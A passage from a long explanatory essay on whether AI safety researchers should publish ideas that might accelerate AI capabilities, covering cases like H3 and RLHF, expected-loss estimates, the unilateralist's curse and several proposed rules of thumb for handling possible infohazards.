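*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) extended H3 into a more general design. It is more explicit about drawing on interpretability research, and describes the tasks that guided the design as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". At 335 million weights, Hyena matched a Transformer's performance using 20% less computation, a speed-up of 1.25×. If that held for the largest models, it would equal about two and a half months of progress at the field's usual rate. But the paper's language models all had fewer than a billion weights, and the retests of other Transformer modifications are a reason to expect a smaller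 gain. Hyena's advantage was much larger for very long texts, where its central operation ran 100 times as fast as optimised attention.

This is an example of alignment-related research feeding into capabilities by a path that would have been hard to foresee. Olsson's team explained how an existing network works. To foresee the effect of publishing that explanation, someone would have had to guess that a different group would turn it into a test for a rival design. The effect so far looks modest, but an interpretability researcher who publishes her explanations and withholds her capability ideas can't assume that the explanations have no effect on capabilities.

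### How many insights came from alignment work?

Lawrence Chan, another alignment researcher who replied to Leake in 2024, thought that "very few (if not zero)" capability insights had come from alignment work. He argued that research normally contributes more to the goal it is aimed at than to a neighbouring one. If interpretability counts as alignment work, H3 probably shows that the number is above zero, but it could still be very small. Chan also warned against counting useful ideas per person, because alignment researchers might be better at machine learning than the average person in the field, and a high count would then reflect their talent rather than the nature of their work.

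In an earlier forum discussion, somebody claimed almost the opposite, that quite a lot of capability advances came from efforts intended for alignment. Asked for examples, they gave OpenAI. Both claims can be true, because Chan was counting ideas and the other person was counting organisations. Greenblatt thought that people concerned about safety may well have brought powerful AI substantially closer, but mainly by working directly on capabilities rather than through their safety research. Christiano similarly thought that the best case against his own group was that its members had helped to train language models, and that RLHF mattered less.

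Chan's claim is about published ideas. The main evidence about withheld ideas is Beren's report that when people finally told him an idea they considered dangerous, it had often been in the literature for years. Together, the two claims suggest that false alarms are common and harmful leaks are rare, but each is only one person's impression.

Chan asked Leake for examples of alignment work that had helped capabilities, and suggested that a trusted third party could verify any that were too dangerous to name in public. Another participant in the same thread said they could list things that nobody should have published, but that listing them would defeat the purpose. If that person was right, the people with the best evidence against Chan's claim will never share it.

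### What the cases leave out

A correct decision to withhold an idea leaves no public trace. Leahy, who went on to lead EleutherAI, later said that the group had delayed or never released several discoveries because of the danger. Some of those decisions may have been excellent, but nobody outside the group can include them in a tally of past judgements.

Harmless ideas come to light more easily, as they may have done in Beren's sample, and this distorts any estimate of how often alarms are false. Let $D$ and $H$ be the numbers of withheld ideas that really are dangerous and harmless, and let $v_D$ and $v_H$ be the chances that an idea of each kind becomes known. The share of false alarms among the ideas that outsiders hear about is then

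$$\frac{H\,v_H}{H\,v_H + D\,v_D}$$

Suppose people withhold ten dangerous ideas and ten harmless ones, and half of the harmless ideas later become public but only one in 20 of the dangerous ones does. About 91% of the publicly known cases will be false alarms, even though the people who withheld the ideas were right half the time.

Published work is selected in a different way. People argue about RLHF because ChatGPT was a major commercial success. They have no reason to write retrospectives about the many alignment methods that never helped a company, so a list of famous cases makes safety research look more hazardous than it is. Leahy's case is famous because he announced his plan and asked strangers to argue with him. A student who quietly deleted a similar model, or quietly posted one that nobody downloaded, would have left no record.

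Three cases would be too few to draw conclusions from, even if they were a fair sample. If 63% of apparently safe work did serious harm, three cases picked at random would still all be harmless 5% of the time. The cases here are neither a fair sample nor clearly harmless. Christiano and Habryka gave estimates for ChatGPT that differed by a factor of about five, even though both knew the same public facts about RLHF and had the benefit of hindsight.

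An idea's influence is easiest to trace in academic papers, because researchers are expected to say where their ideas came from. The link between induction heads and H3 is known because university researchers wrote it down. If engineers at an AI company had read the same study and designed a similar layer for a private model, Chan's count would be one lower, even though the effect on capabilities might have been greater.

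## Does a small chance of being right justify silence?

Suppose the interpretability researcher has read the retests of published ideas and now gives her training trick a 2% chance of working. She might stop worrying and post it, or she might say nothing because even a 2% chance of helping companies build dangerous systems sooner seems too much to risk for a forum post.

### Either false or dangerous

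Ideas like hers are called "fork hazards" on AI safety forums. The short post *Infohazards vs Fork Hazards* uses the term for an idea that is either false or dangerous, and whose holder doesn't know which but usually suspects it is false. One of its examples is an untested insight about how to build a dangerous technology.

The post argues that people can keep an idea to themselves without finding out whether it is false or dangerous, because spreading a false idea is at least mildly bad and spreading a dangerous one is bad for a different reason. The writer has seen onlookers misread this silence. They infer that people who won't discuss a design for AGI expect it to work, and think them gullible because such designs nearly always fail. But those people may agree that the design will almost certainly fail and see little point in describing it.

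Soares drew on this distinction when readers of Kwa's account questioned whether MIRI's leaders had dangerous insights. He said he gave some probability to having ideas that could speed up capabilities if he put his mind to it, which is very different from being confident that any one of them works. Someone can consistently doubt each of their ideas and still think that one may work. If they have 20 independent ideas, each with a 2% chance of working, there is about a 33% chance that at least one works. But a listener who hears only that Soares may have a dangerous idea can't tell whether he has many ideas that are each unlikely to work or a single promising one.

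The argument that a researcher should stay silent whether her idea is true or false is weaker than it looks. Researchers routinely discuss hypotheses that are probably false, because that is how they find out. If she labels her idea as a guess and it is false, each reader loses a few minutes, and somebody may tell her what is wrong with it. The argument also overlooks ideas that are true and harmless, such as a trick that every large company already uses. So she still has to weigh the likely result, a little wasted time and some benefit, against a small chance of serious harm.

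False ideas can occasionally do harm. A commenter on the post said that the Northwest Passage inspired many European expeditions although it didn't really exist, and that a capability idea that doesn't work could similarly lead people to try related ones. Another replied that the failed expeditions at least produced better maps. Someone worried about capabilities would want to avoid that kind of benefit, since a company that tests her trick and sees it fail may find something similar that works.

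### Forty minutes

To compare the costs, she can multiply the chance that the idea works, $p$, by the chance that sharing it causes someone to act on it, $a$, and by the time $t$ by which powerful AI then arrives sooner:

$$\text{expected time lost} = p \times a \times t$$

This calculation reduces the five conditions for harm to three numbers. The first is the chance that the idea is correct and works at scale. The second is the chance that it is new to someone who then uses it because of the researcher. The third is the number of days saved, which is smaller if others would soon have found the idea anyway. With a 2% chance of working, a 20% chance that someone acts and seven days saved, the expected loss is 0.028 days, or about 40 minutes.

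Seven days can be a reasonable estimate even for a trick that is supposed to halve the cost of training, because $t$ measures how much sooner powerful AI arrives, which can be much less than how much sooner the trick does. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) argued instead that small early gains have large effects later because progress compounds. Commenters objected that this doesn't follow from exponential growth. If capability $C$ grows at a rate proportional to itself, $dC/dt = kC$, a sudden 10% gain brings each later level forward only by the time the field would have needed to gain that 10% anyway.

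One commenter thought Conjecture's claim might hold if growth were hyperbolic, for example $dC/dt = kC^2$, where progress speeds up so sharply that $C$ has no limit by a finite date. The answer also depends on when someone else would have had the same idea. Suppose that it raises $C$ by a fraction $\varepsilon$ and that another person would have published it after a delay $\tau$. Under exponential growth, the world where she publishes and the world where she doesn't have the same $C$ from then on, so she has no lasting effect. Under hyperbolic growth, the finite date comes sooner by

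$$t = \tau\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

An idea that raises capability by 10% and appears three months early therefore means losing about eight days. One that doubles capability means losing about a month and a half. Real progress may follow neither curve, but seven days is a reasonable guess for a modest success, and the retests of optimisers give her no reason to expect a bigger one.

The 20% chance that someone acts is probably too high for an untested idea from a stranger. Another participant in the discussion of Leake's post argued that capabilities researchers already have too many ideas, ignore most of those that lack strong evidence, and don't know which ones are correct. If the chance that someone acts is 1%, the expected loss falls to two minutes. If she posts a convincing experiment along with the idea, $p$ and $a$ both rise. With $p$ at 46% and $a$ at 50%, the expected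 loss is more than a day and a half, so publishing a result can be far riskier than publishing the guess it came from.

The calculation also leaves out the possibility that her trick could be as important as the Transformer. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that it would bring powerful AI forward by a year.

| Case | Chance it works | Chance someone acts | Time saved | Expected time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
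| Modest success | 2% | 20% | 7 days | 40 minutes |
| Huge success | 0.1% | 20% | 1 year | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Huge success, ten times less likely | 0.01% | 20% | 1 year | 11 minutes |
| Huge success, ten times more likely | 1% | 20% | 1 year | 17 hours 30 minutes |

The first two rows add up to about 2.4 hours, and nearly three-quarters of that comes from the huge success, whose probability she knows least about. Retests of a few dozen ideas give her some basis for the 2%, but they can't distinguish a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance. She can't confidently rule out any of the last three rows, which differ by a factor of 100.

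She can also keep inventing bigger cases. A 0.01% chance of saving ten years would add another hour and three-quarters, and a 0.001% chance of saving a century would add the same again. No idea can save more time than is left until someone builds powerful AI anyway. But there are also equally small chances of benefit, such as a reader using her post to make a breakthrough in alignment. If she counts only the small chances of harm, she will always find a reason to keep quiet.

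### What sharing is worth

Bringing powerful AI forward by 40 minutes takes that time from everyone preparing for it. A commenter under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* guessed that bringing it forward by a month does about ten times as much harm as a month's extra progress in safety research does good. Safety research is only one of the ways the world prepares, and an earlier arrival leaves less time for all of them. The commenter expected the ratio to rise as more people outside the field responded to AI.

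At that rate, 40 minutes is equivalent to losing 6.7 hours of work by the entire safety field. If the field has 1,000 people, a round number for illustration, that is about 280 days of one person's work. Including the huge success raises the total to about 1,000 days.

Publishing the training trick probably wouldn't help safety research much. There is the same 2% chance that it works, in which case safety researchers could train their own models more cheaply. If it fails, a reader might save her a few weeks by explaining why, and she might judge her next idea better. But she could get much of the same criticism from one careful colleague. If showing it only to that colleague reduces the chance that someone acts on it from 20% to 0.2%, the expected loss falls from 1,000 days to ten.

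An interpretability result could carry the same risk and still be well worth publishing. If it saved 200 safety researchers a week each, the total saving would be 1,400 days. Chan argued in his reply to Leake that alignment researchers may need outside criticism more than capabilities researchers do. Someone who changes a training algorithm can check whether the model's loss goes down, but many alignment problems have no such test, and a researcher can pursue a mistaken idea for a long time without noticing.

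Time may not be equally valuable at every stage, either. Another commenter on Conjecture's post argued that faster progress now is partly offset by slower progress later, because investment, computing hardware and training new researchers still take time. If AI became impressive a year early, powerful AI might arrive only half a year early. That would lose a year now but regain half a year close to the danger, when safety researchers have more realistic systems to study. If time is worth twice as much then, the gain cancels the loss. The commenter still thought that by 2023 faster progress was probably harmful overall, but less so than a simple count of lost days suggests.

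### Kwa's figures

Kwa made a similar estimate for his team at MIRI, which had worried that Soares's way of thinking would spread and help capabilities. In the discussion of his account, he guessed a 15% chance that this way of thinking was useful. If it was, he gave it a 15% chance of spreading even if the team was careful, and a 50% chance if they talked to lots of people but didn't publish. Multiplying these gives a 2.25% chance of a harmful leak if the team was careful and 7.5% if they talked widely. When he had more confidence in the methods, he would have put the chance that they were useful at 45%, which raises the results to about 7% and 22.5%. He stressed that every number was very rough.

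He also used 15% as the chance that sharing the team's ideas would cause large capability externalities. The team had feared that this chance was fixed whether or not the project succeeded, while its chance of a big success was small, perhaps because its members were inexperienced. The project could then easily have done more harm than good. This could happen only if the ideas were good and the team was bad at using them, because if the ideas were worthless, the project would fail but sharing them would be harmless.

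By his later figures, caution reduced the chance of a harmful leak by 5.25 percentage points. If openness would have raised the team's chance of a big success by one percentage point, secrecy was the better choice as long as a leak would do more than about a fifth as much harm as a success would do good. But if the ideas had a 1.5% chance of being useful instead of 15%, a leak would have to do nearly twice as much harm as a success would do good for secrecy to be the better choice.

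Kwa himself said it is hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance for claims like these. He added that people who work on long shots in the hope of a large payoff have the same problem. So a team whose own success is unlikely can't dismiss the danger just because it is also unlikely.

### Does the size of the effect matter?

Leake's post is an argument against this kind of weighing. To researchers who say their ideas are unlikely to have much impact, Leake replied that helping capabilities more than alignment is bad however small the effect, because the chance of catastrophe depends on many small contributions. Leake made the same argument about ideas that are already public, saying that if a ship is 85% of the way out of port, nobody should help it get to 87%.

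This is right when publishing an idea would do harm and bring no benefit. The training trick is close to that, because it has little use in alignment and the researcher can get criticism privately. She has little reason to publish it, whether the loss would be 40 minutes or four seconds. She can still use the size of the loss to decide how much effort to put into keeping the trick secret.

For most safety research, however, people disagree about the direction of its effect, and they can't settle that without considering how much it helps or harms. Leake told researchers to ask whether their work helps alignment more than capabilities, which requires estimating how much it helps each. An idea that brings a solution to alignment forward by a week and powerful AI forward by a day passes Leake's test, even though it helps capabilities. In reply to a critic, Leake agreed that people should take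 whichever action has the best consequences overall, and said the post was for people who don't weigh the consequences or who overrate the benefits of publishing.

Greenblatt applied the same standard when he weighed a 50% slowdown in safety research against how much safety researchers could speed up capabilities, which he put at less than 10% even if they tried. On those figures, publishing looks better as long as a month of safety research is worth about as much as a month's delay to powerful AI. But if a month's delay is worth ten months of safety research, as the commenter guessed, slowing capabilities by 10% is worth more than the 50% of safety research lost. Greenblatt's case would then depend on safety researchers speeding up capabilities much less than they could if they tried, which is surely true of most of them.

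The commenter under Conjecture's post put these quantities into one estimate:

$$\frac{\text{harm from faster capabilities}}{\text{benefit to safety}} = A \times B \times C$$

- $A$ is the number of researchers working on existential safety (preventing AI from causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe), divided by the number of AI researchers. The commenter guessed 1% to 10%.
- $B$ is how much they speed up capabilities if they ignore the side effects, compared with what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. The guess was 10%.
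- $C$ is the harm of bringing capabilities forward by a month, divided by the benefit of bringing safety research forward by a month. The guess was 10.

The product is between 1% and 10%, so on these figures the harm cancels at most a tenth of the benefit. The commenter's own estimate was nearer 1%, because research accounts for only part of AI progress, and much of the rest comes from more computing power and experience with products. Avoiding risky topics also does damage. The commenter thought that if safety researchers gave up 30% of their possible topics, they would do at least two to four times as much damage as if they did 30% less of everything, because more people would crowd into the remaining topics.

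The commenter expected most disagreement to be about $B$. Many people in AI safety seem to put it at about 100%, and at up to ten times that for alignment work they consider good. The harm equals the benefit when

$$B = \frac{1}{A \times C}$$

If $C$ is 10, this happens at $B = 10$ when safety researchers are 1% of the total, and at $B = 1$ when they are 10%. So the people who give the highest values of $B$ have good reason to worry, by their own assumptions.

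The formula also assumes that safety research makes AI safer. Chan suspected that this was his main disagreement with Leake, and the commenter under Conjecture's post made a similar point. If current alignment work achieves nothing, any boost it gives to capabilities makes it harmful, but it would be a waste of time even without the boost. But another of Leake's critics observed that a delay helps only if people do something useful with it, and that they would do less useful work if everyone working on AI risk stopped publishing.

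The commenter's estimate is an average for the field, so it gives the interpretability researcher little reason to think her trick is safe to publish. The trick is a capability idea that came up during safety work, so its own $B$ is much higher than 10% and it does almost nothing for safety. She could accept the whole estimate, publish her interpretability results, and still keep the trick to herself.

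### When the most optimistic person decides

These calculations assume that she alone decides. If several people have the same idea and any of them can release it, the person most optimistic about releasing it decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same, but it took only one person who thought a few rabbits would do little harm.

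In their model, $N$ people each estimate the value $V^*$ of an action. Everyone wants what is best for all, but each estimate includes an independent random error, and each person acts if their estimate is above zero. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the errors (the probability that an error falls below a given size), the chance that somebody takes a harmful action is

$$P = 1 - F(-V^*)^N$$

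Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the action is harmful, with $V^* = -1$. One person acting alone takes it 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does rises to about 50% with four people and 97% with 20. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards acting. Their errors would tend to cancel if they averaged their estimates, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate. *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the similar case of the auction winner who overpays.

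Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position be less willing to act alone. They could pool their evidence, hold a vote, or let one person decide, even someone chosen by an arbitrary trait such as height. If they can't communicate, each could require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. In a version of the model where actions are as likely to be good as bad, the best threshold for that estimate is 0 for one person, 0.54 for two, and 1 for four.

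*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a forum reply, points out that the curse depends on people naively following their own estimates. A careful person would reason that her choice matters only if everyone else stays silent, which suggests that they all judged the idea harmful, so she should probably stay silent too. But if they all reason like this, their silence is no evidence of what they think, and she has only her own opinion to go on. To avoid this problem, each person with a favourable opinion should publish only some of the time. In a group of 15 people whose opinions are each right 75% of the time, those with a favourable opinion should each publish with a probability of about 15%.

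By the reply's formulas, this reduces the chance that someone publishes a harmful paper from 99% to 43%, but it means an 18% chance that nobody publishes a good one. A majority vote has less than a 2% chance of either mistake, so asking other people what they think works far better than trying to work it out alone.

The whole proposal faces a historical objection. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries would have voted against them, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its criticism on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successes better than failures, and that other pressures, such as deference to authority, may have held dissidents back too much. If so, the curse could have pushed them closer to the right amount of independence.

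It's unclear whether other pressures push AI safety researchers toward capabilities work or away from it. Conjecture argued that capabilities work brings money, prestige and publications, so any argument for it needs unusually close scrutiny. A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind answered that his own incentives included discomfort at contributing to the problem and social pressure to work on safety. Researchers under such pressure may already be too reluctant to publish, and if so, a rule that made them more reluctant would make that error worse.

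### An idea with one holder

If the interpretability researcher is the only person with the idea, $N$ is 1 and there is no curse. She should still allow for her own errors, but there is nobody else with the idea to defer to. However, she can't see how many people have it. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas noted in *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, that people in this position "may not even know of each other's existence".

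The physicist Joseph Rotblat was in this position in 1939. He noticed that splitting a uranium atom released more neutrons than it took to split it, so a chain reaction might produce an enormous explosion. He first vowed to tell nobody. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, so his silence alone could not protect the secret. After war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared Germany was working on a bomb. Those conversations set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat.

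If the researcher can't find her idea in the literature, she may suspect that others have thought of it and kept quiet. Their silence is a reason for caution only if they judged the idea dangerous. Some may have tried it and found that it failed, which should lower her estimate of whether it works. A company may be using it and hiding it from competitors, which is no evidence about whether publishing would be good for the world. If many others have the idea and each relies only on their own judgment, one of them will soon publish, and her restraint will gain little time. The unilateralist's curse matters most when several people have the idea and all the others would have stayed silent.

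She can also create the problem herself by asking for advice. If she tells five colleagues, six people can release the idea. With the same figures as before and independent judgements, the chance that at least one of them releases a harmful idea rises from 16% to 65%. The chance is lower if her colleagues promise to keep the idea secret, or if hearing her reasons brings their judgements closer together. But if she requires all six to agree before anyone publishes, the most pessimistic person decides instead. There is then a 65% chance that someone vetoes an idea that would do as much good as the harmful one would do harm.

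## Which rules of thumb have been proposed?

The interpretability researcher can estimate how much time the world might lose because of her training trick, but she has to guess most of the numbers. Several people in AI safety have suggested simpler rules that she could apply on her own. They differ mostly in what she should assume about an idea until she knows more.

### Assume the idea doesn't work

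Leo Gao, an alignment researcher who disagreed with Leake, said in that discussion that capabilities researchers already have too many ideas. He also thinks people badly underestimate how hard it is to find an idea that helps capabilities a lot, and that even most published papers do nothing to bring AGI closer. Chan strongly agreed. Their comments amount to a rule that a researcher should assume her capability idea doesn't work until she has evidence that it does. This rule fits the low success rates in the retests.

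Neither of them specified how much evidence is enough. Suppose she gives the trick a 2% chance, and her tests are as fallible as the one in Kohavi's worked example, with 80% detection and 5% false alarms. After $k$ independent positive results, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{works})}{P(\text{fails})} = \frac{0.02}{0.98}\left(\frac{0.8}{0.05}\right)^{k}$$

One positive result raises the chance that the trick works from 2% to about 25%, and a second raises it to about 84%. So two clean successes would overturn the assumption. But if she compares the trick with the same badly tuned optimiser both times, the tests aren't independent, so the second adds very little.

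Chan makes an exception that describes her trick almost exactly. He asks anyone who finds a cheap way to improve training, and confirms it in small or medium-sized experiments, to reconsider publishing it. He also thinks that a safety researcher who goes out of her way to test a capability idea is basically doing capabilities work, and should perhaps go back to safety. That advice is hard to reconcile with the rule, since she needs a test to overturn the assumption. Chan also warns that people who are too scared to investigate their insights may keep overrating them.

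The rule mainly helps by stopping people from treating every clever thought as a discovery. Gao believes that alignment researchers greatly harm their own discussions by being afraid to say things, and even more by being afraid to think about capabilities at all. He thinks understanding how the best capabilities researchers expect to reach AGI is extremely valuable for alignment, even if those researchers are wrong.

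However, a low chance of success is a poor reason to publish. One forum writer argued that if people post a speculation only because they expect it to be wrong or ignored, they have no reason to post it. A wrong idea can still attract useful criticism, but low expectations only limit the harm and don't create a benefit. The same writer had once posted doubts that language models would ever reach AGI, half-jokingly supposing that barely anyone would read them, but the post received a score of about 400 from forum voters. The writer also warned that an AI system looking for overlooked capability ideas might soon be able to read every obscure post, so it could find ideas that people ignore today.

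### An outsider's one-day idea

*Informational hazards and the cost effectiveness of open discussion of catastrophic risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that if someone with no technical expertise in a field comes up with an idea about catastrophic risk in only a day, the idea is probably obvious to experts, who most likely consider it trivial or harmless. The post makes an exception for people with access to unusual information. It covers catastrophic risks in general and discusses biology more than AI.

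The interpretability researcher is only partly an outsider, because she knows neural networks well but has never worked on optimisers. She had the idea soon after noticing a pattern in her data. By this rule, she should expect optimiser specialists to know about it already, though few of them may have looked at the kind of data she did. It is also hard to say how long an idea took, since she may have thought of the trick in an afternoon, but only after years of studying what happens inside networks.

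The post also suggests that publishing a close variant of something public adds little danger. Researchers have already published many optimisers with claimed speed-ups, so one more claim hardly changes what a company could try. This is less reassuring if her variant works and the others don't.

A specialist in biological risks replied to the post and argued that it was too lax. He said that dangerous people aren't always sophisticated, and that a typical criminal could pick up an idea they would never have had on their own. He therefore wanted to judge novelty by what a fairly uninformed bad actor knows. He also thought that people in the effective altruism movement had an impressive record of coming up with important new ideas, so they might find a dangerous one without exceptional effort. He added that the general idea sometimes accounts for most of the danger because the remaining steps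 are easy.

His point about criminals matters less for a training trick, because the people most likely to use it are experts at companies that train large models. If they all know the trick already, she does no harm by telling them. His other points still apply, since an outsider sometimes sees what specialists have missed.

Publicity can make a company more likely to pursue an idea, even one that experts already know. In a forum discussion of how original safety researchers' ideas are, one participant said he often had ideas that might otherwise never be discovered. Another was sure that somebody at every leading AI company had already had almost any idea a safety researcher could think of. He thought the real obstacle was that this person might not decide what the company works on, or might not believe in the idea enough to put resources into it. If so, a persuasive post by an outsider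 could still do harm by helping an employee win support for the idea.

### Beren's four-part test

Beren proposed a much stricter standard. He thinks people should call an idea an infohazard only if they have strong experimental evidence for all of the following:

- It advances capabilities substantially, by more than the median NeurIPS paper.
- It works on real machine-learning systems at scale.
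- The machine-learning community doesn't already know it.
- It has no safety use, so nobody would expect it to help safety in particular.

The comparison with NeurIPS papers sets a low bar. Judging by the retests of Transformer modifications, the median paper may add almost nothing to capabilities, so an optimiser that reliably saved 10% at large scale would probably add more. Beren doesn't give a number for "substantial", so it's unclear whether 10% would qualify.

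Beren's standard requires an idea to work at scale, but the interpretability researcher can't afford to show that her trick works at a billion weights. By that standard, she shouldn't call it dangerous, and she would need help from someone with a great deal of computing power to find out whether it is. Many of those people work for the companies she is worried about. Anyone who gets the evidence will also have a working method, which is much easier to copy than her whiteboard arithmetic.

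The condition that an idea has no safety uses is hard to interpret. Even a method that only makes training cheaper has some safety use, so on a strict reading almost nothing would meet the condition. Christiano developed RLHF for alignment, so the test would never have classed it as an infohazard, however much it helped to sell chatbots. A more workable version would exempt only ideas whose benefit to safety is large compared with their effect on capabilities.

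Beren designed the test to prevent false alarms like those he had seen, and he asked readers to use common sense rather than treat it as absolute. Colleagues can use it to ask something specific when a researcher claims to have a dangerous secret. But it requires so much proof that most dangerous ideas would fail it in their early stages.

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected to using the test as a general criterion, though he said it might have been an improvement at Conjecture, where Beren had worked. He understood Conjecture to be trying to get ahead of everyone else in some capabilities. His own alignment research mostly didn't depend on doing that.

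One of his objections is that the test only helps researchers label an idea, when they have to decide what to say, to whom and in what setting. If AGI requires a fundamentally new approach, he expects that somebody has already proposed it and that few people believed them. A random person who proposes it again is probably doing no harm, even if they are right, because people make such claims all the time. But a prominent researcher who proposes it in a keynote speech might change what the field works on, and so might someone who controls funding, explains ideas unusually well, or publishes code that anyone can run.

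By this reasoning, the risk depends heavily on how the interpretability researcher publishes the trick. Few engineers would notice one sentence about it at the end of a long paper. If she instead published a program that halves the cost of training with one changed line, an engineer could try the same idea in minutes.

Byrnes also objected to the requirement that an idea work at scale. He imagined a world with modern aeroplanes but no rockets. Early rockets would be far worse than aeroplanes, and they wouldn't work at all until someone invented rocket fuel. Inventing the fuel would be important progress towards a rocket, but it wouldn't improve any aeroplane. In the same way, an early piece of a new approach to AI might not improve any existing system. Byrnes thinks the most hazardous AI work may be that of obscure theoretical neuroscientists. Their models do nothing impressive, but anyone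 who fully understood the brain could build a very powerful AI.

This objection is strongest for people who, like Byrnes, expect powerful AI to need such a new approach. People who expect it to come from improving current systems have less reason to worry about ideas that don't improve those systems. The objection also hardly applies to the training trick, which is supposed to make current systems cheaper and should produce a measurable saving if it works.

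If researchers accept the objection in full, they can defend almost any idea as a missing piece of some future system, and no experiment could prove them wrong. Beren wanted to solve this problem. Requiring researchers to say what the missing pieces are, and what the finished system should be able to do that current ones can't, could limit it.

### Wait for somebody else to publish

Byrnes himself starts instead by asking whether capabilities researchers will probably find and publish the idea anyway, if it is true, before anyone builds powerful AI. If so, he may keep it to himself and work on something else until they publish it, even if the idea has some use in alignment. After that, he can discuss it freely.

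The approach works well for a fork hazard because a researcher who follows it doesn't have to know in advance whether his idea is right. If it's wrong, nobody publishes it and he hasn't wasted time on it, and if it's right, somebody else publishes it no sooner than they would have anyway. If the interpretability researcher also writes down her idea with the date, she can learn from a later publication that she was right and how many months ahead she was.

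In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, Byrnes describes refusing to tell another researcher how he thinks AGI might work, because his opinions are "either wrong or infohazards". When the researcher protests that the answers would help them do good safety research, Byrnes suggests that, while they wait, they prepare for each possible answer or choose a different problem. He points to lists of open problems, including one of 200 interpretability projects.

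Waiting is more costly if important safety work depends on the idea. Let $s$ be the share of safety research that can't proceed without it, $\tau$ the delay before someone else publishes, and $a$ the chance that someone acts on the idea if she shares it now. Suppose that the idea raises capabilities by a fraction $\varepsilon$, and that losing a month before powerful AI does $r$ times as much harm as an extra month of safety research does good. By waiting, she delays safety research by at most $s\tau$. Under the hyperbolic growth discussed earlier, sharing an idea that someone uses brings powerful AI closer by $\tau\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Waiting is therefore better if

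$$s < \frac{r\,a\,\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

The length of the delay cancels out, and so does the chance that the idea works, because an idea that fails does neither good nor harm. With $r = 10$, $a = 20\%$ and $\varepsilon = 10\%$, she should wait unless more than about 18% of safety research depends on the idea. If the idea raises capabilities by only 1%, the threshold falls to about 2%. Under exponential growth, sharing has no lasting effect on capabilities, so any safety research that depends on the idea would be a reason to share it. Almost no safety research depends on the training trick, so waiting delays very little of it.

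For other ideas, the calculation may understate the harm of waiting because it counts a month of safety research as equally useful whenever it happens. Byrnes himself argues that safety researchers will be short of time just before AGI arrives, and that hiring more people won't make up for it. Some conceptual research takes years, and people may take years more to accept the results. If an essential idea becomes public only shortly before AGI, the research that depends on it may come too late.

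The idea may also never become public. Byrnes considers the case where DeepMind discovers it and keeps it secret from competitors. He would be happy with this, because DeepMind's safety team could do the alignment work that depends on the idea, and the company could move more slowly. But if Tan is right that companies hold alignment research they can't publish, outsiders might get neither the idea nor the safety work based on it, and they would never learn that they could stop waiting.

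Safety researchers who keep capability ideas to themselves may leave their colleagues unprepared. In 2023 programmers began to build systems such as AgentGPT, which repeatedly prompt a language model to pursue a goal by itself. A forum commenter who worked on AI research tools said some people had expected this, but many others concerned about alignment were surprised. He worried that secrecy could make the problem worse, since capabilities researchers were openly discussing where the field was heading. He still mostly favoured keeping the existing rules on secrecy.

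Another forum writer proposed the opposite rule, that most people should stop worrying about speeding up AI and think only about how to reduce its risks. He believed that fear makes people too suspicious of uncertain benefits and too ready to believe in uncertain harms. Byrnes answered that some actions speed up AI a lot for almost no benefit, and that people who have decided not to think about speeding up AI can't recognise them. Byrnes prefers to judge each case separately, although he finds this stressful and says he will never know whether he is making the right decisions.

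### Steiner's technology tree

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, suggested drawing a map of which discoveries lead to which, like the technology trees in strategy games, where players must unlock some inventions before they can reach others. Yellow points mark technologies that lead to a safe superintelligent AI, and red points mark those that lead to a dangerous one. He assumes that the most reckless developers will start building either kind as soon as it becomes available. The aim is for humanity to reach a yellow point before a red one.

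Some of the other players want to discover as much as possible, some want profitable technologies, and some want to reach superintelligence of any kind quickly. A discovery is good in Steiner's sense if unlocking it improves the chances of winning, given what all these players will do with it. The same discovery could be good in one situation and bad in another, so nobody can classify it in isolation or by its author's intentions.

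Leake proposes judging an idea by a single ratio, whether it helps alignment more than capabilities. Steiner found such ratios useful for recording a conclusion but not for reaching one. To start people thinking, he suggests asking whether others would also want to use the technology and what they could do with it besides alignment work. He worries more about making new kinds of capability possible than about making existing products 5% better.

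The training trick does badly on these questions. Everyone who trains large models would like to use it, and for any purpose. On the map, cheaper training leads towards almost every later technology that needs a large model, whether yellow or red. It helps whoever spends the most on training, and the researcher has no particular reason to think those spenders are heading for a yellow point. Her interpretability results might lead more directly to yellow points.

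Steiner also used the map to question the reassuring idea that one person's work is too small a part of the field to matter. He estimated that about 300,000 people worked in AI and 300 on alignment. But only about 50 papers at ICML 2022 were about robustness, or how well systems handle unusual inputs, so one good paper would be about a fiftieth of the conference's work on the subject that year. Most of those papers dealt with present-day problems. Steiner guessed that an alignment researcher studying the kind of robustness that matters for superintelligence would have only about ten effective competitors.

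This is a good reason for people in neglected areas to be cautious about assuming that others already have their ideas. It matters less in a crowded field like optimisers, so the interpretability researcher can more safely assume that others have her trick than that they have some of her safety ideas.

A map like this is limited by what the person drawing it knows. Hardly anyone would have drawn an arrow from induction heads to H3, for instance. People also disagree about the colours. One reader argued that if existing computers weren't powerful enough for an AI to take over, every point on the map might still be yellow. Another thought that computers had already passed the danger threshold and that only the lack of a good enough algorithm was preventing disaster. Steiner accepted that there are few general rules for drawing the map and that some people may find other methods more useful.

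### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Evidence needed | Likely error | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume it doesn't work (Gao, Chan) | None to start with; several independent successes to overturn it | Ignoring a rare idea that works, or never testing it | Untested ideas in a crowded field |
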